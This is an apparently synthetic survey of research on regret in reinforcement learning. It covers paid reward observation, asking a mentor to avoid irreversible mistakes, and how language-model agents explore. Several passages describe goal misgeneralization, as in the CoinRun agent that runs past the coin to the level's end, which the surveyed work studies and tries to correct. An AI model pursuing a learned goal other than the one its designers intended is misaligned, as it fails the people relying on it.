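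*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that received no reward in the new levels but kept learning from what it observed there. It went back for the coin in situations where a standard agent stayed stuck. The paper also shows how success rates can mislead. The standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, and the difference could be due to better avoidance of monsters and lava.

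### The same regret, different harm

A mouse that sits in the corner has a regret of nearly 1 and does no damage. The agent that followed the wrong bot ended up worse off than if it had done nothing. Regret does not register this difference, because it measures only the distance from the best policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore propose two other reference values. The baseline value is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the return if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want, for example if every block in a carefully built Minecraft city were replaced by a random one. A return V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

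V ≤ baseline − η · (baseline − orthogonal)

In one of the grid examples, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. If the best possible return is 10, an agent that earns 7 has a regret of 3 and loses about a tenth of the baseline value. If the baseline were 2, the same agent would still have a regret of 3 but would improve on the baseline by 5. The orthogonal value is hard to calculate outside such examples, but the baseline alone is enough to distinguish an agent that helps too little from one that does harm.

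### What low regret implies about an agent's internal model

An agent with low regret in many altered environments must have learned something about how those environments work. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's regret is at most δ under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero when δ is 0.

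The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor decides whether to give a treatment that is worth 1 more than no treatment if the patient is ill and 1 less if not. Nobody tells us the probability p of illness that the doctor works with. We announce that, with probability q, the next patient comes from a ward where everyone is ill, and otherwise from the usual ward. The advantage of treating is

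q + (1 − q)(2p − 1)

A doctor with zero regret starts treating when this reaches 0. If that happens at q = 0.375, then p = 0.2. Repeating the procedure with every patient made to smoke, for example, would reveal how the doctor thinks smoking affects illness. A doctor whose regret can be as high as 0.1 might start treating anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the p we infer could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27.

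The theorem has demanding conditions. The regret bound has to hold for changes to every relevant variable, and for random mixtures of such changes. The best decision has to depend on the environment, and the theorem allows for rare exceptions in which the probabilities happen to cancel out. The agent is also told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because anything the agent needs to know when it is told about the changes, it also needs to know when it isn't. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the reward. That excludes the mouse, because each move changes its position. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended, and in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions.

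An agent can have an accurate model of its environment and still pursue the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions for any goal defined on the same variables. A mouse could therefore know the maze perfectly and use that knowledge to reach the corner instead of the cheese. High regret for the true goal is therefore not evidence of a bad model, although low regret across many changes is evidence of a good one.

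In June 2026, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* took up the case in which nobody tells the agent what has changed. The paper calculates how much a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between two environments that look the same at some point but require different actions there. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one term for each environment:

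η = regret / (probability of reaching the point × γ^t × cost of a wrong action there)

where t is the number of steps it takes to get there. If an agent with a regret of 0.05 always reaches the point after five steps, a wrong action costs 0.5 and γ is 0.99, each η is 0.105 and the distance is at least 0.79. A second theorem adds that if the memory also suffices to predict returns for a rich enough set of goals, one can approximately reconstruct from it what each action does.

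The paper's experiment uses a T-shaped maze in which the controls for up and down are sometimes swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end in 19% of episodes, less than the 50% it would get by guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. An agent that saw its last few positions and actions reached the right end in 88%. When an agent first arrived at the fork, the researchers could not tell from its internal state which controls applied, whether or not it had memory. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and returned, they could tell with at least 97% accuracy.

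This example illustrates the theorem but does not quite meet its conditions. An agent that knew the controls would pass the fork only once, so the theorem applies to the first visit. Guessing on that visit already produces regret at or above the theorem's limit.

A recurrent network, which carries its memory from step to step, succeeded in 78% of attempts when it saw its positions and actions but not which controls applied. Its regret compared with a perfect agent is therefore 22 points. The same kind of network also reached only 78% when the researchers told it which controls applied. With that second network as the reference policy, the hidden controls account for none of the 22 points. Each score is uncertain by about 12 points, but the results suggest that the main difficulty was training the network.

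## Paying to see the reward: active learning with costly feedback

An agent in training usually sees its reward after every step for free. Outside games, measuring the reward often costs money. In a clinical trial, for example, it may require an expensive medical test. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that earn a reward at every step but see it only if they pay.

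### The price of a look

At each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to observe the reward, at a fixed query cost c. It collects the reward either way. For a bandit, Krueger and colleagues define regret over n steps as

regret = expected sum, over all n steps, of μ* − (reward earned) + c · (1 if the agent looked, otherwise 0)

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option. The reference policy knows the best option from the start and never needs to look, so every payment counts in full towards the agent's regret.

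Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and another always pays either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal probability. The second averages 0.55, so an agent that never looks should choose it every time. An agent can instead choose the second option once, pay to see the reward, and then keep to whichever option is better. After the first step, it earns 0.9 half of the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.7 on average. Compared with never looking, it gains

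0.15(n − 1) − c

With n = 11, the look is worth up to 1.5. If it costs 1, the agent that looks has an expected regret of 0.15 + 1 = 1.15, while the agent that never looks has 0.15 × 11 = 1.65. No policy with the same initial beliefs could have an expected regret below 1.15, so the regret of 1.15 comes from missing information, like the 0.08 in the T-maze.

Choosing the second option without paying to see the reward would teach the agent nothing, so exploring a bandit only makes sense if the agent also looks. Looking early is best because the agent has more steps left to use what it learns. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to look for some number of steps and then never again, because an agent that declines to look now will know no more at the next step and will have less time to benefit from looking.

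### Why the value of a look is hard to compute

One look is enough in this example, but many may be needed when payoffs are random. Suppose the second option pays 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.2, equally likely, and otherwise pays 0. It averages 0.4, less than the known 0.5. If the agent looks once and sees a 1, its estimate rises to exactly 0.5, which gives it no reason to switch. A single look is therefore worth nothing, and an agent that values looks one at a time would never start. Two 1s in a row raise the estimate to 0.56. This happens 20% of the time, so with 1,000 steps left, two looks add an expected 0.2 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 12 in reward, before subtracting their cost.

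An exact calculation is impractical because it has to consider every possible series of observations. For K options with rewards of 0 or 1 and n steps, the number of situations grows in proportion to n^(2K), which is 10¹⁸ for three options and 1,000 steps. Standard shortcuts for bandits don't help either. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws one guess about the rewards from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, so the agent would have no reason to pay for information.

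The cost also makes regret grow faster. It takes roughly 1/Δ² tries to tell apart two options whose average payoffs differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse option costs Δ, so finding out costs about 1/Δ. If every try also needs a paid look, it costs about c/Δ². Not finding out costs up to nΔ. The hardest Δ is the one for which finding out and not finding out cost the same:

- Free rewards: 1/Δ = nΔ, so regret is about n^(1/2).
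- Paid rewards: c/Δ² = nΔ, so regret is about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

Over a million steps with c = 1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 against 10,000.

### Rules of thumb for bandits and small environments

For bandits, Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the current favourite. Call this number m. It then pays for a look only if

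c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the favourite now)

where α is a setting. Otherwise it commits for good. In tests over 10,000 steps with costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but its performance was more consistent when the cost changed. Two of its competitors ignored the cost altogether, and sometimes did badly as a result.

In environments with several states, the agent also has to decide where to look at the reward. Every route through a T-maze goes up the stem, so learning the reward on a stem square could not change the agent's route. The agent sees where its moves lead even when it doesn't look at the reward, so it can sometimes learn the layout first and save its looks for states where the reward could change what it does.

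Krueger and colleagues compared two approaches in small environments. One simulates whole learning runs in environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, and picks a single number of looks to allow for every action in every state. The other estimates separately, for each state s and action a, how much better an agent would do if it knew that reward, and allows

N(s, a) = k · (episodes left) · (value of knowing the reward) / c

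looks, where k is a setting. The second approach did better in an environment where the agent had to pass through most of the states anyway. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, it earned more reward but spent so much on looks that a cheaper version of the simulation approach came out ahead. When a look cost 10, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent began with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these small tests as a rigorous evaluation.

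Sometimes the reward is slow to compute. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) train agents to improve molecules. Scoring one molecule can take minutes, so a neural network predicts the scores and the agent trains on these predictions. From time to time, the program calculates the true score of a molecule that the agent has recently visited and retrains the network. The agent is looking for molecules better than those in the initial data, and the network's predictions are least reliable for such molecules.

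### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Looking at a reward helps only if the agent can still change course afterwards. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example from Marcus Hutter in which the agent cannot. In one of two possible environments, action A leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and action B leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. In the other, A leads to heaven and B to hell.

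Over m steps, an agent that chooses A has a regret of m in the first environment and 0 in the second. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret is pm in the first and (1 − p)m in the second. At least one of these is m/2 or more, so every policy has linear regret in at least one environment, meaning that its regret there grows in proportion to time. Careful exploration does not help, because the agent learns which environment it is in from its first action, when it is too late to act on the knowledge.

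Mistakes are easier to recover from in the T-maze, because an agent that turns the wrong way can walk back for a penalty of 0.16. Leike shows that recoverability makes low regret possible. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the loss in future value, compared with following the best policy all along, shrinks to 0 as time passes. Under further conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling then has sublinear regret, so its average regret per step approaches 0.

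### Asking a mentor

If a wrong action may be fatal, the agent needs information before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The payoff of each step is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its regret is

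regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe)

Even a low average risk can make failure likely over many steps. A car that completes each trip safely with probability 99.99% has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips safely. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as T grows.

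They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent never asks in most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

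The guarantee needs three further assumptions:

- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step drops by at most a constant times r.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn. Formally, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.
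- The agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has asked about.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, which it updates by asking the mentor at random moments. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took the action this policy recommends. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. If n numbers describe a situation, regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the algorithm asks at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

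This agent only tries to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with traps and no restarts. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. Under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

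The proof splits regret by adding a reference policy in the middle, which takes the mentor's actions in the states that the agent reaches:

regret = [mentor's reward − reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states] + [reward for the mentor's actions in the agent's states − agent's reward]

The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second measures how much worse its actions are in those states. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the first is T − 1 and the second is 0, because every action in hell is equally bad. Some earlier work measures only the second kind of regret, and by that measure the agent in hell would be successful.

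Regret is measured against the mentor's policy, so the agent can have zero regret and still perform badly if the mentor does. The bounds are also weak when situations are complex. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, they allow the agent to ask about 32,000 questions for n = 1 but 530,000 for n = 10, which is more than one question every two steps. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also point out that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

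### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent that fails to notice what has changed may ask too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. They placed it in 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere and let it hand individual steps to an expert, a second agent trained on such levels. Asking for help carried no penalty, but they compared methods at equal rates of asking.

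They first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. All five versions of this rule did better than getting no help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A detector of unusual observations did better, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image.

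Asking at random worked clearly better than the rules based on how unsure the agent was about its actions, and about as well as the detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because some random questions come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

Random asking still left a lot of room for improvement. Two further rules did far better than all the others, but the team trained them directly on the test levels, which would rarely be possible in practice. One used the image and had the agent ask on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal representation and had the agent ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

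Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not include the coin. If so, two scenes that differ only in the coin have a distance of zero in that representation. An agent that measured familiarity by that distance would run past the coin without asking, however strict its threshold, so the guarantees for asking a mentor would not apply.

### Choosing which preferences to ask for

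For language models, feedback often comes from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treat this as a bandit problem in which the learner proposes two answers and decides whether to ask which one is better. Instead of adding a price to regret, they count questions separately. Their algorithm asks only when its uncertainty about the comparison exceeds a threshold. Apart from logarithmic factors, it guarantees

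regret ≤ d²/Δ and questions ≤ d²/Δ²

where d is the number of features that describe an answer and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and one that falls short of it. Halving Δ doubles the limit on regret and quadruples the limit on questions.

Neither limit grows with the number of rounds n, whereas the worst-case regret with paid rewards grows as n^(2/3). The two results are compatible because the n^(2/3) rate comes from cases where the difference between options shrinks as n grows, while Ji and colleagues assume the difference is fixed. They also assume that the algorithm knows Δ and that reward is a linear function of known features.

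A language model meets none of these conditions, so the practical version, ADPO, replaces the formal measure of uncertainty with the strength of the model's own preference. If the model strongly prefers one answer, ADPO uses that preference as the label. Otherwise, it queries the true label. (The printed formula reverses this rule, as the text and experiments make clear.) The theory does not cover ADPO. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

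| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| Standard method, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Standard method, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO scored slightly higher than the standard method with about half the labels. But stopping the standard method early saved nearly as many labels and lowered its score by only 0.06 points, so most of the later labels added little on these benchmarks. Without the model's own labels, ADPO scored below the standard method stopped early, even though it used more true labels. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own labels, with little evidence that it selected questions well. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they do not measure the regret that the theory is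 about.

### Which simulated rewards to check

Language-model agents can also practise in a simulator, where another language model predicts the next web page and whether the task succeeded. This reduces the need for slow or costly real interactions, but the predicted rewards are sometimes wrong, and checking one means running the same actions in the real environment. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines which rewards are worth checking in the shopping environment WebShop.

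Their main training method, GRPO, makes eight attempts at each task and scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group about which attempts were better. The effect of a wrong reward therefore depends on the other seven. Here are three cases, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

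| Simulated result | True result | Wrong rewards | Average change in advantage after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 8 failures | 8 | 0 |
| 8 successes | 7 successes | 1 | 0.66 |
| 4 successes | 3 of those 4 succeed | 1 | 0.44 |

Mao and colleagues use a simple text classifier to estimate each attempt's chance of real success, draw many possible sets of true results from these estimates, and calculate how much the advantages would change on average. They then check the 4 groups out of 16 with the largest expected change. Checking the group with the most errors would be a waste here. A neural network trained on the same labels was 17 percentage points more accurate than the classifier but did not lead to better choices. The agent trained using the network solved 54.6% of 500 development tasks, compared with 61.4% for the one trained using the classifier.

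In the main comparison, the agents trained for 75 updates in the simulator and then for 45 more with some rewards checked. The agent trained with the new rule succeeded on 62.0% of the development tasks, compared with 58.2% when the team checked the groups with the most expected errors and 55.0% when it checked groups at random. For agents trained from scratch, the new rule had a smaller average lead over random checks, of 3.0 points over three runs.

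The team had reserved another 500 tasks for a single comparison fixed in advance. On these, the new rule led to 332 successes and random checks to 322. This difference is not reliable, since its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4 percentage points and a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally good. The new rule was a net 14 successes ahead on the 17 tasks that featured one particular product, so random checks were 4 ahead on the other 483. The comparison used a different training method, which also adjusts the unchecked rewards, and the new rule's lead with that method had been small on the development tasks too. The result therefore does not refute the larger gains with GRPO, but those gains have not yet been tested on reserved tasks.

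The success rates also don't account for the data needed to fit the classifier. Fitting it took 13,248 checked attempts and up to 99,197 actions in the real environment, about three times as many as one training run from scratch uses for its own checks. Krueger and colleagues' definition of regret would include this data collection, though it can be shared across several training runs. A classifier fitted to only 1,024 attempts needed at most 7,686 actions. In the one run that used it, the agent solved 67.2% of the development tasks, compared with 62.0% for random checks.

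## Language models in unknown rooms: separating exploration from use of what was found

An agent gives up reward when it explores, even if gathering information carries no explicit penalty. A language model that plays the same unfamiliar game several times can lose reward this way in every episode. Its score alone does not show whether it failed to find the best rewards, or found them and failed to collect them.

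### Learning within the context

A language model's context is the text it receives before it writes its next words. When the model acts as an agent, a program describes the current situation in the context, the model replies with an action, and the program adds the action and its result. When the episode ends, the program starts another in the same environment and keeps the record of past episodes in the context. The model can then go straight to a reward it found in an earlier episode, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

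### The exploration gap and the exploitation gap

Grams and colleagues split the regret of such an agent with the help of an oracle, a reference policy that knows only what the agent has observed so far and makes the best possible use of it:

exploration gap = best possible return − oracle's return

exploitation gap = oracle's return − agent's return

The exploration gap is the reward that the agent has not yet discovered how to get. The exploitation gap is the reward that the agent could have collected, given what it had found, but did not. The two gaps add up to the agent's regret.

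In the worked example, the best possible return is 15. The agent first takes the best route it knows and earns 9. In the next episode it tries a new route and earns only 3, but it finds a connection that makes a return of 12 possible.

| Episode | Oracle's return | Agent's return | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| New route | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

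Regret doubled, even though the agent has learned more and can now earn 12 at any time. The exploration gap reflects this progress, falling from 6 to 3.

Grams and colleagues treat the full gap of 9 between the oracle's 12 and the agent's 3 as reward lost to exploring, which is slightly too high. The agent could have earned 9 by repeating the familiar route, so it lost 6 by taking the detour. The other 3 is the improvement from 9 to 12. The oracle's score includes this improvement because it is based on all the information the agent has at the end of the episode, some of which the agent lacked at the start.

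### Treasure Rooms and mazes

Grams and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024. In Treasure Rooms, the agent moves through a grid of rooms with randomly placed balls worth 1 to 10 points. An episode ends when the agent collects three balls or takes the number of steps needed to reach the farthest room. The mazes have fewer rewards, and an early wrong turn puts more of them out of reach. The layout, balls and starting point stay the same across episodes.

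The environments came in four sizes. Models with downloadable weights had ten runs in each environment and closed models had five. The models had instructions to explore and gather information about the balls. The table gives some of the results for the last episode, averaged over all versions of Treasure Rooms and scaled to the maximum return. The last column shows how much of the environment each agent had visited, on average.

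| Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Random actions | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

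Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less regret than o1-mini but left far more undiscovered. Only Mistral Large 2, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a clearly smaller exploration gap than an agent acting at random. The others kept returning to the first good balls they found. Every model did worse in the mazes, and coverage fell as the grids grew.

Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have smaller exploration gaps, and the trend was statistically significant. But the comparison covered eleven models that also differ in size and training, so it doesn't show that better reasoning caused the smaller gaps.

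A large exploitation gap may reflect deliberate exploration, especially in models instructed to explore. When the team told Mistral Large 2 to exploit instead, its exploitation gap stayed minimal, so it could evidently use what it had found. To tell whether an agent is unable to collect a reward or is still exploring, an evaluator has to instruct it to stop exploring for at least one episode.

### What the split requires

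This method requires calculating the oracle's return. In Treasure Rooms, a program does this by searching for the most rewarding route between the balls that the agent has seen, but few environments are simple enough for that. Grams and colleagues tried Llama 3.3 as a substitute for the oracle and found the results unreliable. If the substitute overlooks a good route that the agent has seen, the lost reward counts as a lack of exploration.

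The rules also have to be deterministic, because chance can produce gaps that don't reflect a fault in the agent. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%, and the agent has tried each once, winning 1 on the worse machine and nothing on the better one. An oracle that goes by this record picks the worse machine and earns 0.5 on average. If the agent picks the better one anyway, its regret is 0, which the formulas split into an exploration gap of 0.1 and an exploitation gap of −0.1.

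Even without randomness, the exploration gap depends only on rewards. In the T-maze with a known exit on the left and an empty right arm, the gap is 0 whether or not the agent has ever looked to the right. Grams and colleagues tested many layouts, which makes it less likely that an agent scores well through this kind of luck.

When an agent is unsure of its situation, it may be fairer to compare its action with the best one given its own beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using gpt-oss-20b in a grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. When the model reasoned before acting, the loss from acting against its beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss from uncertain beliefs rose from 0.214 to 0.314.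 But the model could see the whole grid, and the beliefs estimated after reasoning identified its square correctly only 13% of the time in held-out test positions, so some of the 0.314 probably reflects poor estimates of its beliefs.

### Measuring without an oracle

*LatentGym* replaces the oracle with a second agent. One agent plays the first few of ten related tasks, then another receives the full record and plays the rest. Researchers can compare how well agents explore by changing only the first agent, or how well they use a record by changing only the second.

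The team applied this method to two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a number-guessing game. One had trained on whole series of related tasks and the other on single tasks. Later reward was 13% to 30% higher when the series-trained model, rather than the single-task one, used the record, and 1% to 17% higher when it did the exploring. The benefit of better exploration also depended on which model used the record. After six tasks, the better explorer's record raised the weaker user's reward by 17% but the stronger user's by only 3%. The method therefore ranks agents against each other but does not measure how much reward they all missed.

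In some of the failures in *LatentGym*, the models clearly failed to use what they had found. In one game, the models had to guess a hidden number between 365 and 10,365, and it always fell between 1,400 and 2,400. After nine rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that every answer so far had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but then opened with 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o also restarted their search from the middle in a game where the answer was always one of the same three numbers.

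Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, count wasted moves. Their agent walks through a partly hidden grid and has to find and complete tasks in the right order. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to an unvisited square or a task it could now complete, or if it goes round in circles. The error counts as an exploration error if only exploring would have helped, an exploitation error if only completing a known task would have helped, and both if either would have helped.

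Across 13 models, exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. The design of the task explains much of this, because an agent cannot complete a task that it has not found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. The error measure counts only moves that no sensible strategy would include, so a low count does not mean that an agent explored in the best places.

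### Simple scripts against language models

In January 2026, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Failing to Explore*, compared language models with scripts a few lines long on three search problems that contain traps:

- HillSearch: find the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at one point at a time. The curve has many moderate hills and one tall, narrow one.
- TreeSearch: find the most valuable node of a tree. Some branches pay well at first and then level off, while others start low and end high.
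- MaxSatSearch: set a list of true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. One condition counts many times over, and gives no feedback until all of its variables are right.

The score is the best value found divided by the best possible value. A poor guess uses a turn but doesn't lower the score, so there is no exploitation gap, and the exploration gap is 1 minus the score. The table shows scores with 48 queries.

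| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

The script for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range and the rest close to the best point so far. In the example runs that the team examined, the small model Qwen2.5-7B instead settled on an early hill and spent most of its queries nearby. In TreeSearch, it followed a branch to the end however low the rewards. The scripts had an advantage because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. Each column shows a single instance of its problem, but tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern.

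In these results, stronger reasoning ability did not always go with better exploration. Qwen3-4B, a small model, beat GPT-5 by a wide margin in TreeSearch. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer lowered its HillSearch score with 36 queries from 0.85 to 0.61. The main comparison did not include GPT-5 itself with longer reasoning.

Splitting the queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. An ideal searcher would gain nothing from this, since it could make the same queries one after another in a single run. The models gained because starting afresh stopped them from sticking to their first idea. Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also helped.

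*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar early commitment when outcomes depend on chance. A model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to pick one helper in the first few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. The count-based rule UCB favoured the better helper much more reliably. However, choosing the worse helper all 50 times gives only five fewer correct answers on average than always choosing the better one, and telling the two apart with confidence takes several hundred trials.

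### Training that reduces exploration

Reinforcement learning on tasks can make a model explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues put models into three text environments without a task and gave them up to 100 steps to find out what they could. They measured coverage, the share of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions that the model discovered. Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after training that rewarded only completed tasks. Almost all of the fall came from a simulated laboratory and a crafting game, while coverage of the household environment ALFWorld hardly changed.

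Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2% to 12.6% after training, apparently because it stopped sooner. Before training it used between 37 and 63 of its 100 steps, depending on the environment, and afterwards it used only 7 to 12. Training that rewards finishing a task gives an agent no incentive to continue when there is no task.

The remedy is to reward coverage directly. During training, one attempt in six has no task, and the agent's reward is the share of the list it discovers. The agent can also explore before it gets a task, summarise what it found, and then use the summary. The table shows average success rates for Qwen3-4B.

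| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the model that had practised it. Poor exploration can lower performance by filling the context with incomplete or irrelevant notes. Ye and colleagues compared explorers by giving each one's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B. Its success rate rose by 8.6 points with notes from Claude Opus 4.5, which had covered 89.5% of the lists, and fell by 2.2 points with its own notes.

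Coverage weights every item on the list equally, so it can differ from the exploration gap. An agent that has found nine of ten items may have missed the only one that matters. Coverage also requires someone who knows the environment to write the list, at least for training.

Another remedy is to train the model on its total reward over a series of episodes, so that it gets credit for a discovery in the first episode that leads to reward later. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and *LatentGym* both do this. In *LatentGym*, models trained on series of ten tasks collected on average 39% more reward than models trained on single tasks.

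### New candidates or second readings

When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide how often to recheck what it has already found. Karim and Keon tested this in a simulated laboratory in *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026). The agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and names one candidate at the end. Every reading is off by about 7%. The task is close to classical active learning because the agent chooses which candidates to measure.

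Karim and Keon divide the shortfall much as Grams and colleagues do:

exploration loss = best candidate's value − value of the best candidate measured

selection loss = value of the best candidate measured − value of the candidate chosen

Both losses are calculated from true values, which the agent never sees. Suppose the best candidate is worth 8.76 and the agent has measured two candidates worth 8.0 and 7.6. If their readings are 7.7 and 8.1, it chooses the second. The exploration loss is 0.76 and the selection loss is 0.4, even though the second was the obvious choice given the readings. Measuring each candidate again might have corrected the order, but would have used two measurements that could have gone to new candidates.

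The table shows the share of measurements that went to candidates the agent had already measured, and the true value of its final choice. One set of candidates is artificial, and the other comes from real measurements of the protein GB1, with the letters scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The best possible value is 8.76 in both sets.

| | Re-tests, artificial | Choice, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Choice, GB1 |
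|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

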